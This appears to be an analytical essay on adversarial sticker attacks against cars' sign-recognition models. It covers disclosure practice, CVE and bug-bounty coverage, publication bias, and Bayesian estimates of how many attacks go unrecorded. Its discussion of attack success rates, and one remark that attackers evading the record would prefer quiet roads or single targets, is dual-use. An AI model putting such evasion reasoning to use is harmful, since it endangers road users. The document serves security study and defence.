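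The engineers find no faulty line of code because the error comes from a very large number of values set during training, and nobody can simply correct the wrong one. They can retrain the model with pictures of altered signs, but this may make it worse at recognising ordinary signs, so they have to repeat their other tests before releasing it. They could also leave the model unchanged and have the car check the model's readings against a map. Both solutions take longer than adding a length check, and older hardware may not be able to run them.

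Testing the fix is even harder, because a few failed attacks are weak evidence that it works. To show with 95% confidence that the original sticker now works on fewer than 5% of passes, the engineers need to see it fail 59 times in a row. At the pace of the tests on the roof, that would take about three hours for one sticker in one kind of light. Even then, somebody could design a new sticker to fool the retrained model. Engineers haven't agreed on how many stickers, distances and lighting conditions they must test before calling the weakness fixed.

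This also makes it hard to agree on a publication date. With a software bug, the sensitive information is the bug itself, which loses most of its value to attackers once cars have the update. Wang and colleagues used methods that other researchers had published between 2018 and 2022, so the sensitive new information was which car the methods worked on. Without a reliable fix, there is no obvious date on which that information becomes harmless.

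In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that people report problems in AI systems ad hoc, without the structure that software security has, and propose a separate process called "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure". In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of the three admits that their paper doesn't discuss the drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the process. The Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* favours applying existing security policies to machine learning, partly because too many organisations don't know that their machine-learning systems have vulnerabilities. Carmakers already have people who receive security reports, so it seems easier to start by having them handle reports about trained models too, although this would not give them a way to test a fix.

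### CVE identifiers

Experts disagree about whether a weakness in a trained model should get a CVE identifier. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places evasion and poisoning outside the traditional scope of the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds badly to a hostile input is only applying its trained parameters, and that the fault lies in the application that failed to detect or limit the input. It regards a model backdoored through poisoned training data as a possible exception.

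Under NVIDIA's argument, the vulnerability in McAfee's test would be in the cruise control, which accepted a sudden jump to 85 mph without checking it. This view is sensible for cars because engineers can add such a check without retraining anything. But a researcher would also need to know how the car uses the reading before she could say which product is vulnerable.

The CVE catalogue contains at least one evasion case, CVE-2019-20634, which concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. Researchers collected the filter's scores for messages, built a copy of its model and used the copy to work out which emails would get better scores. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into three groups, including "Adversarial AI", but still considers it unclear whether the CVE system is ready for AI-related vulnerabilities.

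The email filter was one company's product, but many weaknesses in trained models are much more general. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, published a note on misclassification attacks that applied to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, including practically every neural network in a car. The warning is correct, but it is too broad for an owner or a regulator to learn from it whether a particular car misses stop signs.

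In 2026, a researcher whose sticker fools a car's sign recognition might get a CVE identifier for the weakness but can't count on it. A lack of CVE entries for sign recognition is therefore only weak evidence that the cars are secure.

### Bug bounties and Pwn2Own

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays for a privately reported vulnerability. *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* describes a bug that Curry found in 2019 after experimenting with the function that lets owners name their car. Attacks that use stickers on road signs fit less well into Tesla's programme, because its policy limits research to the "security mechanisms" of the infotainment system, the gateway between the car's networks, the control units Tesla has developed and Tesla's energy products. The Autopilot computer may count as one of those control units, but a sticker doesn't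 attack any security mechanism in it.

Tesla promises not to sue researchers who follow its policy or ask the police to investigate them. For approved researchers working on registered vehicles, it also promises not to treat their access as a violation of the anti-hacking law and not to bring certain copyright claims. In return, researchers must give Tesla reasonable time to correct the problem before publishing and must not expose anyone to unsafe conditions. The policy doesn't mention adversarial inputs, so researchers who test them, for example with stickers, have reason to ask Tesla whether their work is covered before relying on these protections.

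Researchers may also be paid for reporting a flaw. Tesla has listed rewards of $100 to $10,000 on its bounty page, mostly for flaws in its websites, and has decided on vehicle findings case by case. Other manufacturers may have different terms.

Pwn2Own Automotive, the contest that Bieri's team entered, pays much more. Under the 2026 rules, its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, offered up to $500,000, before bonuses, for remotely taking over Tesla's Autopilot computer. But contestants must make the target run their own code or extract sensitive information from it. Tricking a car into misreading a sign achieves neither, since the car's software still runs as its developers wrote it. The Tesla targets are also computers on a test bench rather than complete cars, so contestants cannot drive them past a sign.

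A typical winning entry took control of a Tesla infotainment unit through its USB port, according to Help Net Security's *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (2026). Over three days, 38 teams revealed 76 previously unknown vulnerabilities and won $1,047,000, or about $13,800 per vulnerability, according to Response.jp's *自動車サイバーセキュリティコンテスト、過去最多76件の脆弱性発見…優勝はドイツチーム* (2026). The organisers plan to start releasing details 120 days after the contest, depending on the progress of repairs. A skilled researcher who needs the money therefore has good reason to look for software bugs and leave attacks on road-sign recognition to university researchers.

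### The agreement about the four cars

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results, including the one whose car missed the stop sign with two of the stickers. They also agreed with the companies not to reveal which four of the five listed models they tested. They describe this as the least anonymity they could offer, because the list contains only one model they didn't test.

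For someone who owns one of the five models and knows nothing else about the tests, there is a one in five chance that the researchers didn't test that model, a three in five chance that they tested it and no sticker worked, and a one in five chance that it is the vulnerable one.

There are good arguments for publishing the findings without naming the cars. Naming the vulnerable car would tell attackers which model to target, while its owners could do little except watch for stop signs themselves. The evidence against it also comes only from slow drives on a sunny roof. Buyers might switch to an untested brand that could be worse. Manufacturers may also be more willing to listen to researchers who don't embarrass them. The study's more general findings, such as how the cars store signs in memory, are just as useful without the names.

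Much of the harm falls on owners of the vulnerable car, who don't know that they have more reason than other drivers to distrust the stop-sign display. A regulator reading the paper can't tell which manufacturer to question. NHTSA could ask the researchers or demand answers from all five companies, but the agency would first have to decide that the matter was worth pursuing. Wang and colleagues describe notifying manufacturers but don't mention a regulator.

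Leaving the car unnamed also prevents outsiders from checking whether the manufacturer has done anything. If the paper had named the car, another team could rent one next year, repeat the test and publish the result. Instead, the manufacturer can leave the weakness in place without public pressure, although the private warning would make it harder to claim in court that it didn't know.

The agreement also offers little protection against a capable attacker. Someone who could make the stickers could also rent all five models and try them out, which would take days. The anonymity mainly deters casual imitators, who would struggle to make a working sticker anyway.

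Withholding the names for a while seems reasonable on balance, but the paper gives no date for ending the secrecy. The companies could have agreed to let the researchers name the cars to NHTSA immediately and to the public after a fix, or after two years at the latest. That would have kept most of the benefits. Manufacturers might have refused, but researchers don't need their permission to publish. McAfee named both Tesla and Mobileye, so owners of the 2016 cars could learn that Tesla wasn't going to fix them.

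### Successes, failures and missing code

Journals and conferences prefer striking results. A team that tries one sticker on one car and sees no effect has little to write about and will probably move on. The study of the four cars is an exception. Its attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations, but the failures were interesting because the study tested several cars, contradicted earlier claims and offered an explanation.

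An invented example shows how much the preference for successes can distort the picture. Suppose that many teams each try one combination, that 6.67% of them succeed, as on the roof, and that every success appears in print but only one failure in ten does. If *s* is the true share of successes and *k* the share of failures that get published, then

- share of successes in print = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)) = 0.0667 / (0.0667 + 0.1 × 0.9333) ≈ 42%

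A reader who takes the published papers at face value would think such attacks work about six times as often as they do. Nobody knows the real value of *k*, however, and some successes also stay unpublished, for example when a security firm tests a car under a confidentiality agreement. Those missing successes would lower the share of published results that are successes.

Small tests make the problem worse. The two earlier studies that included a production car tried each attack on it only once, as Wang and colleagues confirmed with the researchers. A sticker that works half the time has a 50% chance of showing a perfect success rate in a single try. That may be why the FTE method fooled an unnamed car in one of these studies but none of the cars on the roof. The unnamed car may also have been a different model, but outsiders can't check because neither paper names its cars.

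The researchers who developed RP2, SIB and FTE may have withheld their code to keep it from attackers, or may not have found time to tidy it up, since academics get less credit for publishing code than for publishing papers. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the three methods with advice from the original researchers. Against research models, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copies are therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures on the cars, but establishing this took extra work. A carmaker that wanted to test its own cars would have to do the same work. Wang and colleagues promised to release their own code and data.

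A search in late 2026 found no survey of how often researchers warn manufacturers before publishing an attack. Even a good count would need careful interpretation, because a team that has tested only a public research model has no obvious manufacturer to warn. Four of the six earlier studies of stickers and posters tested only such models.

### What a count of papers measures

The number of published attacks can grow without any growth in the threat, though people sometimes treat it as a sign of one. The number depends on how many teams work on the subject, how many attacks each team tries, how many of those succeed and how many of the results get published. A government grant can double the number of teams even if no criminals are interested in attacking road signs. Researchers could publish a hundred papers a year even if the base rate λ of real attacks were zero.

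The six earlier studies appeared in 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the gap in 2020 and 2021 does not show that attacks stopped. The same caution applies to Pwn2Own, where contestants found 76 vulnerabilities, 27 more than the year before. The organisers had also increased the number of target categories from four to six, so contestants had more to attack.

Papers and real attacks could influence each other. A publicised attack on a robotaxi would probably attract research money, and a well-publicised paper might give an attacker an idea. Measuring either effect would require comparing the numbers of papers and attacks over several years, but nobody has a usable count of attacks.

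## What the absence of recorded attacks shows about their frequency

Nobody has a usable count of attacks in traffic. Some people argue that attacks must be rare because hardly any are on record, which assumes that the recording probability *q*, the chance that an effective attack becomes public, is high. Others argue that attacks must be happening because they are easy to carry out and hard to see, which assumes that *q* is low. Apart from the stop-sign T-shirt in Arizona, the record is empty, so the calculations start with a count of zero.

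### The argument that attacks are rare

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. If effective attacks were common, people would notice many of them.
2. Investigators would trace many of the noticed attacks to a deliberate act.
3. Many of those findings would become public.

Since no such findings are public, effective attacks are not common.

A lack of news about an event is often good evidence that it didn't happen. In an essay for the Illinois Times, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives the example of a fan who hears no news of a star player's transfer and can reasonably conclude that the team still has him. But a friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen over two decades. He said he would have heard about it, but the news had given the subject little coverage.

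Goldberg has worked out what separates the good cases from the bad ones. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions, which can be applied to cars as follows:

| Condition | Attacks on cars |
|---|---|
| A source covers the subject | Yes, there are incident databases, crash reports and the press |
| Its coverage is reliable | Doubtful, because most of these sources need a crash, some harm or an odd story |
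| Enough time has passed for a report to appear | For older events, but perhaps not for last month's |
| The source is silent | Yes, apart from the T-shirt |
| The person drawing the conclusion would have picked up a report | Only partly, because the search behind this count left out NHTSA's crash reports and the case studies in ATLAS |

The absence of recorded attacks is evidence that attacks are rare only if attacks are reliably recorded. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because drivers may not notice an attack, investigators may lack the data to attribute it, and manufacturers can keep their findings private.

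Even if few attacks become public, the lack of records can still rule out very large numbers of them. If only one effective attack in a thousand became public, a million attacks would produce about a thousand records, so an almost empty record would rule out a million. It is unclear how much smaller a number the record could rule out.

### The argument that attacks must be happening

The opposite argument also has three premises:

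1. Attacks are easy.
2. If something harmful is easy, somebody will do it.
3. Attacks are hard to see, so the record would be empty anyway.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. McAfee's sticker worked on two Teslas, but most of the stickers Wang and colleagues tested failed on production cars.

The second premise is a common assumption in computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, quotes a textbook's claim that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". He objects in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that this can't be true for everybody. The internet had about two billion users at the time, so users would outnumber even two million criminals by 1,000 to one. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

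Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, argues that finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

The effort an attack requires matters for cars too. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many victims takes hardly any more effort, and he excludes attacks that require physical proximity. Altering 1,000 road signs takes roughly 1,000 times as much work as altering one. But each altered sign can affect every car that passes, so altering signs scales better than picking pockets. Tampering with a model update would scale very well. Herley's argument is also about criminals who want money, so it doesn't cover people who alter signs for fun.

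The third premise may well be true, but it only explains why any attacks would go unrecorded. It gives no reason to think that attacks are happening. If attacks leave no records, the record would be empty whether there had been a thousand attacks or none.

Herley argues that no number of quiet years can refute the prediction that a weak password will be guessed, because the prediction has no time limit. He has used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. A lack of records likewise cannot refute the claim that unseen attacks are happening somewhere. To make that claim testable, its supporters would have to commit to numbers, such as at least ten effective attacks a year, with one in ten becoming public. They would then expect at least one record a year, and the chance of eight years without any would be at most about 0.03%.

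### How much an empty record should change a belief

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, finds that absence of evidence is evidence of absence under two main conditions. Somebody must have looked, and the evidence must be more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it doesn't. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the clean snow is no evidence either way.

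Only some attacks enter the public record, so an absence of recorded attacks is some evidence that attacks are rare, but weaker evidence than if every attack were recorded. Stephens doesn't calculate how much such an absence should change an estimate of how often attacks happen, but this can be calculated using the probability that an attack gets recorded.

Let λ be the base rate, the number of effective attacks per year, and let *T* be the exposure in years. The expected number of attacks is then λ*T*. If each attack has the same chance *q* of becoming public, independently of the others, the expected number of records is λ*qT*. Now divide the whole period into *n* short slices, each with a chance of λ*qT*/*n* of producing a record. The chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − λ*qT*/*n*)ⁿ, and as the slices get shorter this approaches

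- P(no record) = exp(−λ*qT*)

Statisticians call this the Poisson model. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there were no attacks or that the expected number was 100, and then learns that the record is empty:

| Recording probability *q* | Chance of an empty record if 100 attacks were expected | Remaining belief in the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

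With *q* at 0.001 the empty record hardly matters, and with *q* at 0.05 it almost settles the question.

The formula contains λ and *q* only as a product. Ten attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of being recorded, produce the same expected number of records as 1,000 a year with a 0.1% chance, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the public record alone.

Bradshaw and Blei (2024) face this problem in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, which uses official figures from 1,973 American colleges. In 42% of the yearly entries, the college had no reported assaults, and one such college had 36,000 students. A zero could mean that the campus was safe or that victims didn't go to the authorities, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

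### The rule of three

An upper limit on the number of attacks follows from asking how many there could have been before an empty record became implausible. By convention, implausible means a chance below 5%. Setting exp(−λ*qT*) equal to 0.05 gives λ*qT* = 2.996, or about 3, so

- 95% upper limit on the expected number of effective attacks, λ*T* ≈ 3/*q*

This is a version of the *rule of three*, which medical researchers use when a side effect doesn't occur in a trial. If none of *n* patients has it, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. For cars, these are questions about *q* and *T*.

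To get a value for *q*, we can multiply the chances of the steps between an effective attack and a public record. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Chance, if the previous step happened |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the wrong output | 0.1 |
| Somebody investigates it | 0.2 |
| The investigation attributes it to a deliberate act | 0.2 |
| The finding is reported and published | 0.25 |
| All four (*q*) | 0.001 |

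The upper limit is then about 3,000 expected attacks over eight years, or about 375 a year. If *q* were 0.5, the same empty record would give an upper limit of 6 expected attacks over the eight years.

*Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence that it is.

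The limit of 3,000 is very sensitive to the four guesses. If each step is twice as likely as guessed, *q* is 0.016 and the limit falls to about 190. If each is half as likely, the limit rises to 48,000. Few people know any of these chances to within a factor of two.

The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. An empty record with *q* at 0.001 is compatible with 3,000 attacks, but it is even more compatible with none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns of the same mistake in drug safety, where the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody observed. It also reports that regulatory guidance advises against calculating a side effect's frequency from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. Public records of attacks are more like those reports than like a trial in which someone examines every patient.

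A single *q* also averages over attacks with very different chances of becoming public. Suppose that 1 in 100 effective attacks causes a serious crash and has a 30% chance of becoming public, while each of the others has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average *q* is then about 0.0031, nearly all of it from the crashes, which gives a limit of roughly 970 attacks in total. Without the assumption that 1 attack in 100 causes a serious crash, an empty record limits the attacks that cause one to about 10, but the others only to about 30,000.

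### Starting from an earlier estimate

The rule of three does not account for what people believed before they looked at the record. A Bayesian calculation starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes those beliefs, and updates it using the record. The usual prior for an unknown rate is a Gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and it represents roughly what someone would know after seeing *a* attacks in *b* years of perfect observation.

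The prior density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × exp(−*b*λ). Multiplying it by the chance of an empty record, exp(−λ*qT*), changes only the exponential part, so Gamma(*a*, *b*) becomes

- Gamma(*a*, *b* + *qT*), with mean *a* / (*b* + *qT*)

As an example, take *a* = *b* = 1, which means an initial estimate of one attack a year, and eight years without a record. (How to choose a sensible prior is a separate problem.)

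| | *q* = 0.001 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of perfect observation that the record is worth (*qT*) | 0.008, or about three days | 4 |
| Mean before looking at the record | 1 a year | 1 a year |
| Mean afterwards | 0.99 a year | 0.20 a year |
| 95% upper limit afterwards | 2.97 a year | 0.60 a year |
| 95% upper limit from the rule of three | 375 a year | 0.75 a year |

If the probability *q* that an attack is detected and publicly recorded is 0.001, eight years of public records contain about as much information as three days in which every attack would have been recorded. The absence of recorded attacks therefore barely changes the estimate of how often they occur.

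The two upper limits for *q* = 0.001 differ by a factor of more than 100. The Bayesian limit was already 3.00 attacks a year under the prior, and the empty record lowered it only to 2.97. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should give the limit before and after the update, because a reader who saw only the final figure might think that the empty record had ruled out more than three attacks a year.

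### When *q* is also unknown

Both methods so far treat *q* as known. Suppose instead that someone considers 0.001 and 0.5 equally likely values of *q*. It would be a mistake to put the average, about 0.25, into the formula, which would give a mean of 0.33 attacks a year.

This is much too low, because an empty record is also evidence about *q*. With the same prior as before, the chance of an empty record is 1/(1 + 8*q*), which is 99% if *q* is 0.001 and 20% if *q* is 0.5. After eight empty years, the low value has a probability of 83%, and the correct mean is 0.83 × 0.99 + 0.17 × 0.20, or about 0.86 attacks a year. Frequent attacks remain plausible when *q* is uncertain because each empty year also suggests that the recording system doesn't work.

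If someone knows nothing about *q* and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the averaged chance of an empty record is (1 − exp(−*M*))/*M*, where *M* is the expected number of attacks. This doesn't drop below 5% until *M* reaches 20, compared with 6 when *q* is fixed at its average of 0.5. Very large numbers of attacks also remain possible, because the averaged chance is still 0.1% when *M* is 1,000, whereas it is practically zero with *q* fixed at 0.5.

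Vague priors on both *q* and the rate can prevent the calculation from giving a finite estimate. Bradshaw and Blei cite a 1998 proof by Moreno and Girón that the expected number of events is infinite when every value of *q* is equally likely and the rate has one of two standard vague priors.

Correcting for unrecorded events requires information from outside the record. Bradshaw and Blei use a national survey of Americans that includes crimes they did not report to the police. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tests corrections on medical data by estimating all the visits of people with diabetes from their inpatient visits alone. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the model scores 749 with an allowance for the missing visits and 37,400 without one. The correction works only with enough prior information, such as a national reporting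 rate.

Such information doesn't have to be perfect. In simulations for *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), the estimates still reflected the uncertainty reasonably well when the prior moderately overestimated the reporting probability. The paper recommends a prior that is informative but not too strong.

A survey like the one on crime wouldn't work well for cars. Crime victims usually know that something happened to them, but most drivers whose car overshoots an altered stop sign probably don't. Someone would have to measure *q* by another method.

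### Measuring *q* with planted tests

One way to estimate how many attacks go unrecorded is to stage some, with the consent of the car owners and the manufacturer's managers, and count how many are detected and how many are then reported. The altered signs would stand on a closed road. Over several months, the owners would drive there on ordinary errands, for a research site, for example, knowing that some of the signs may be altered but not when. The managers would not tell the staff who monitor the fleet. Companies already test their employees with fake phishing emails in much the same way.

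Suppose the researchers plant 20 effective alterations and no driver or monitoring team notices any of them. If the true chance of noticing is *p*, the probability of 20 misses is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% at

- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The 95% upper limit on the chance of noticing is about 14%. The rule of three gives 15%, which is slightly too high because the sample is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an exact formula like this one for small medical studies, partly because it lets researchers choose a confidence level other than 95%. At 99% confidence, the limit here would be about 21%.

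An upper limit on the chance of noticing an attack does not limit the number of attacks. If the other three steps have the chances assumed above, *q* is at most 0.0014, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of at least 2,150 attacks. Twenty failures to notice would therefore show that an empty record is little evidence that attacks are rare.

To cap the number of attacks, the tests have to succeed. If people noticed 15 of the 20 alterations, the chance of noticing would be at least 54%, and the limit on attacks would fall to about 550. (The overall confidence is then somewhat below 95%, because the calculation combines two limits that could each be wrong.)

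Testing the whole chain at once isn't practical. If *q* is 0.001, only one planted attack in a thousand would get through every step, and confirming that *q* is no higher would take about 3,000 tests without a single record. It is cheaper to test each step separately:

- **Investigation.** Drivers bring 20 complaints about wrong speed limits to dealers, and the researchers count how many dealers pass them on to the manufacturer.
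- **Attribution.** Investigators receive 20 case files, half from planted signs and half from ordinary errors. Including the ordinary errors shows how often investigators see an attack where there was none.

But multiplying the results assumes that the cases in each test resemble those that would have reached that step. A misreading that a driver reports is probably more striking than the average one, so a dealer may be more likely to take it seriously. Researchers could allow for this by using only complaints from drivers who noticed a planted sign.

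Planted tests can't cover some steps. Researchers would have to reveal the test before a false report of an attack reached a regulator or a newspaper, so they couldn't measure whether a company would publish a report of a real attack. Evidence of intent is also hard to stage, because a test has no motive, witness or video for the police to find. Researchers can also only guess how real attackers would hide the evidence.

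Drivers who know about the test will also watch the dashboard more closely than usual, and monitoring staff may hear rumours of it. Both would inflate the measured chance of noticing an attack, so the estimated upper limit on how often attacks happen would be too low. A search in late 2026 found no published test of this kind on cars.

### Campaigns and single attacks

The formulas assume that attacks are independent. Real attackers may repeat a method that works, so a campaign of many similar attacks by the same people is at least as plausible as a series of unrelated ones.

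If each attack in a campaign of 200 independently has a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A large campaign would therefore be much harder to keep out of the record than a single attack. The repeated marks would also make the individual attacks easier to attribute.

However, the 200 chances may not be independent. If the manufacturer's software keeps no image of the first sign, it won't keep one of the other 199 either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that investigators have the means to recognise this type of attack and that, if they do, each attack has a 10% chance of becoming public. Each attack still has an average chance of 1%, but the campaign has only a 10% chance of leaving a record, because in the other 90% nobody could recognise any of the attacks.

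For an empty record, this makes a large difference to the upper limit:

| How attacks occur, with an average *q* of 0.01 | Chance that a campaign leaves a record | Upper limit on campaigns | Upper limit on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, unrelated attacks | – | – | 300 |
| Campaigns of 200, independent chances | 87% | 3.5 | 690 |
| Campaigns of 200, 10% chance that anyone can recognise them | 10% | 30 | 6,000 |
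| Campaigns of 200, all recorded or none | 1% | 300 | 60,000 |

Grouping attacks into campaigns more than doubles the upper limit on the number of attacks, even in the most favourable case, but it gives a stricter limit on the number of groups of attackers. An empty record might therefore be consistent with hundreds of altered signs but only three or four people or groups altering them. The second number is probably more useful to the police.

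One altered sign on a busy road resembles a campaign in this respect, although it counts as a single attack. If 200 cars misread it and each misreading has an independent 1% chance of leading to a record, *q* for that sign is 87%. If the sign is on a quiet road and only three cars pass and misread it, *q* is about 3%. An attacker who wants to avoid the public record should therefore prefer a quiet road or a single target. An empty record is weakest as evidence about those attacks.

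### Growing fleets and software updates

Exposure depends on the number of cars as well as the number of years, since a robotaxi company with ten cars offers fewer targets than one with ten thousand. Suppose a fleet doubles every year, from 1 car in the first year to 128 in the eighth. The total exposure is 255 car-years, and about three quarters of it falls in the last two years.

If a court case or an investigation normally takes two years to become public, only the first six years have had time to produce records. Those years contain 63 of the 255 unit-years, about 25%, so the upper limit on the attack rate is about four times as high as a calculation using all 255 unit-years would give.

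The limit for the coming year also depends on whether attacks occur at a constant rate per year or per car. With *q* at 0.001, the limit for the past eight years is 3,000. If the rate per year is constant, the limit for next year is 375. If the rate per car is constant, the limit for next year is about 3,000, because next year's fleet of 256 units will have as much exposure as the previous eight years combined. The empty record can't show which assumption is right. The number of people who want to alter signs probably doesn't double whenever the number of cars does, but a larger fleet makes it more likely that an altered sign will be passed by a car that can misread it.

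Software updates can change λ suddenly. A retrained sign recogniser may resist a sticker that fooled the old one, or be fooled by one that didn't. If the current version has been in use for three months, only those three months are direct evidence about it. Even with *q* at 0.5, the upper limit for that version is 24 effective attacks a year, compared with 0.75 for a version that has run unchanged for eight years. Using the older years as well requires some confidence that the versions share weaknesses. They may not, since McAfee's sticker didn't work on later Mobileye systems in preliminary tests.

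Updates can also improve monitoring. Suppose *q* is 0.001 for six years, and then better logging raises it to 0.1 for two. The sum over the eight years is 6 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.1, or 0.206, and the limit on a constant yearly rate is about 15, compared with 375 if *q* had stayed at 0.001. The last two years contribute nearly all of the sum, so a manufacturer that starts monitoring properly can soon get a useful limit from the absence of recorded attacks.

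Better monitoring may produce the first records of attacks, which could be mistaken for an increase in attacks. In Bradshaw and Blei's data, reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. The model's results suggest that victims became more likely to report. Anyone who sees recorded attacks on cars rise from zero to five after a logging update should check whether the update explains the rise before concluding that attackers have become more active.

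### Small counts

The same method works if there are a few cases on record. With *k* records, the upper limit is the expected number at which *k* or fewer records would have only a 5% chance:

| Records (*k*) | Upper limit on expected records, λ*qT* | Upper limit on attacks, *q* = 0.001 | Upper limit on attacks, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 12.6 |
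| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 | 15.5 |

A single record also sets a lower limit on the expected number of attacks. If the expected number of records were below 0.051, the chance of seeing even one would be less than 5%. With *q* at 0.001, one record therefore implies at least 51 expected attacks, and the simplest estimate, *k*/*q*, is 1,000.

In the Bayesian calculation, a Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior becomes a Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *qT*) posterior. With the earlier prior and *q* at 0.001, one record in eight years raises the mean from 1 attack a year to 1.98. The expected number of records in eight years under these values is only 0.008, so even one would be very surprising. It would be sensible to check whether *q* is really that low before accepting the new mean.

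The man who wore the T-shirt wanted an audience, so his attack had a high chance of becoming public. Applying a *q* of 0.001 to it would wrongly imply about 1,000 hidden attacks on the basis of one video.

It is better to calculate separately for attackers who want an audience and attackers who don't. If 80% of attacks staged for an audience become public, one record gives an estimate of 1.25 such attacks and an upper limit of about 6. For attackers who don't want an audience, the count is still zero and the limit is still 3/*q*, but nobody has measured *q*. If the cars' logs showed that the Waymos had stopped for the man rather than for the picture, the count for attacks with an audience would also fall to zero, and its limit would fall from about 6 to just under 4.

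## Estimating the frequency from comparable events and attackers' motives

When the absence of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, an estimate of their frequency depends mainly on the prior. Analysts can base that prior on how often people do comparable things and on what an attacker would gain.

### Choosing a comparison

A *reference class* is a group of similar events whose known frequency serves as a starting estimate. An insurer that knows nothing about a particular 19-year-old driver, for example, can start from the crash rate of other 19-year-olds. It could also start from the crash rate of drivers in the same town or with the same car, and each rate would give a different premium.

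The altered sign on the country road raises the same problem. Whoever altered it vandalised a road sign, interfered with a vehicle's sensing and attacked a machine-learning system. Each description puts the act in a different class of events, and events in some of these classes are far more common than in others.

A good reference class has a reliable count of events and a known exposure. Its events should also resemble attacks on learned components in motive, skill, cost and risk of arrest, because these factors largely determine whether people act. No class is strong on every criterion, so it helps to compare several, chosen before calculating the frequency each one implies. The empty record of attacks on cars can't serve as a class, because the calculation uses it later and would count it twice.

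### Lasers pointed at aircraft

People who point lasers at aircraft act from a distance with cheap equipment, often for no obvious gain. Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). The yearly count had more than doubled between 2018 and 2023, from 5,663 to 13,304, according to FAA figures.

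The measure of exposure is harder to choose. American air traffic control handles about 16 million flights a year, and there is roughly one strike per 1,500 flights, or one a year per 31,000 US residents. For a robotaxi company that makes 100,000 trips a week in cities with 10 million residents, the rate per flight would imply about 3,500 attacks a year, and the rate per resident about 320. The lower figure seems more sensible, because the number of people willing to attack probably matters more than the number of targets.

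Pilots generally notice a laser at once, and there is nearly always a person behind it, but that person is hard to find. *Aviation Safety* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the FAA received completed follow-up questionnaires for only about 12% of 8,221 incidents over one year. It also counted 44 prosecutions between July 2016 and September 2020. Pilots reported about 27,000 strikes in that period, and the authorities identified 232 suspects, or 0.86%, according to *GAO report says less than 1% of laser-aircraft incidents result in fines* (2022). Most of those suspects had aimed at police or media aircraft, mainly helicopters, which can hover and locate the source.

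Pointing a laser at an aircraft takes no skill, whereas most of the stickers that researchers tested against production cars failed. The rate of laser strikes therefore probably overstates how often people use specially designed patterns against cars, though it may be a better guide to crude stunts such as the stop-sign T-shirt. Officials and aviation groups told GAO that cheaper and more powerful lasers could explain the rise in strikes up to 2021, so the rate for cars could also jump if somebody sold a ready-made product for misleading them.

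### Interference with satellite navigation

Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). IATA also collects flight data that shows when an aircraft loses its GPS signal, so its count of these losses doesn't depend on pilots noticing them. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (IATA, 2026) gives 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional because airlines may still submit data for that year.

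If the flights in this programme were typical, aircraft worldwide would have lost the signal about 2.2 million times in 2025. That is roughly 80 times the American rate of laser strikes per flight. The flights may not be typical, though, and a lost signal doesn't prove that anyone interfered with it.

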